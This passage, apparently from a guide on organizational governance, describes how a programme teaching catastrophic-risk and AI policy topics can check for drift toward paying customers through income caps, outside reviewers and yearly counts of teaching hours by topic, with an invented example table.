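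A programme that limits how much of its income can come from one customer can test the limit by publishing its largest customer's share each year and recording every customer request to change the content. If the organizers accepted every request, the limit is probably not protecting them from customer pressure. A record with no requests could mean that customers don't interfere, or that the organizers guess what customers want and teach it without being asked.

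Outside reviewers can catch changes that the staff no longer notice. They should know the subject well and have no financial link to the programme or its customers. Each year they could compare the syllabus with the programme's stated purpose, attend a few sessions unannounced and publish their conclusions. CFAR has a less formal approach, publishing its principles and plans and inviting criticism. Salamon intends to review the principles every three months and announce any changes. Public criticism costs nothing, but critics who have only read about a workshop may miss what happens in it. A review is probably working if the reviewers sometimes find problems and the organizers then fix them.

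Counting teaching hours by topic each year is the most direct check. In this invented example, the organization looks healthy because it is teaching more overall.

| Topic | Hours in year 1 | Hours in year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk and frontier AI policy | 360 | 300 | −17% |
| Law and compliance | 60 | 160 | +167% |
| Ordinary security | 40 | 80 | +100% |
| Other | 40 | 40 | 0% |
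| Total | 500 | 580 | +16% |

The share of time spent on catastrophic risk has fallen from 72% to 52%, and the hours spent on it have fallen by 60, so the paid courses are not simply funding more of the original work. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a teacher on parental leave. To make it harder to explain away every fall, the organization could decide in advance that a drop of more than 10% will pause new contracts until the board has discussed it.

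Staff who classify sessions by topic may be tempted to label a compliance session "AI safety". Two people, at least one of them from outside the organization, can instead classify the sessions independently, using the slides and exercises and without seeing who paid. If they often disagree, the categories need clearer definitions. The count should also include the time staff spend writing new material, because that time may shift to paid courses a year before the teaching does.
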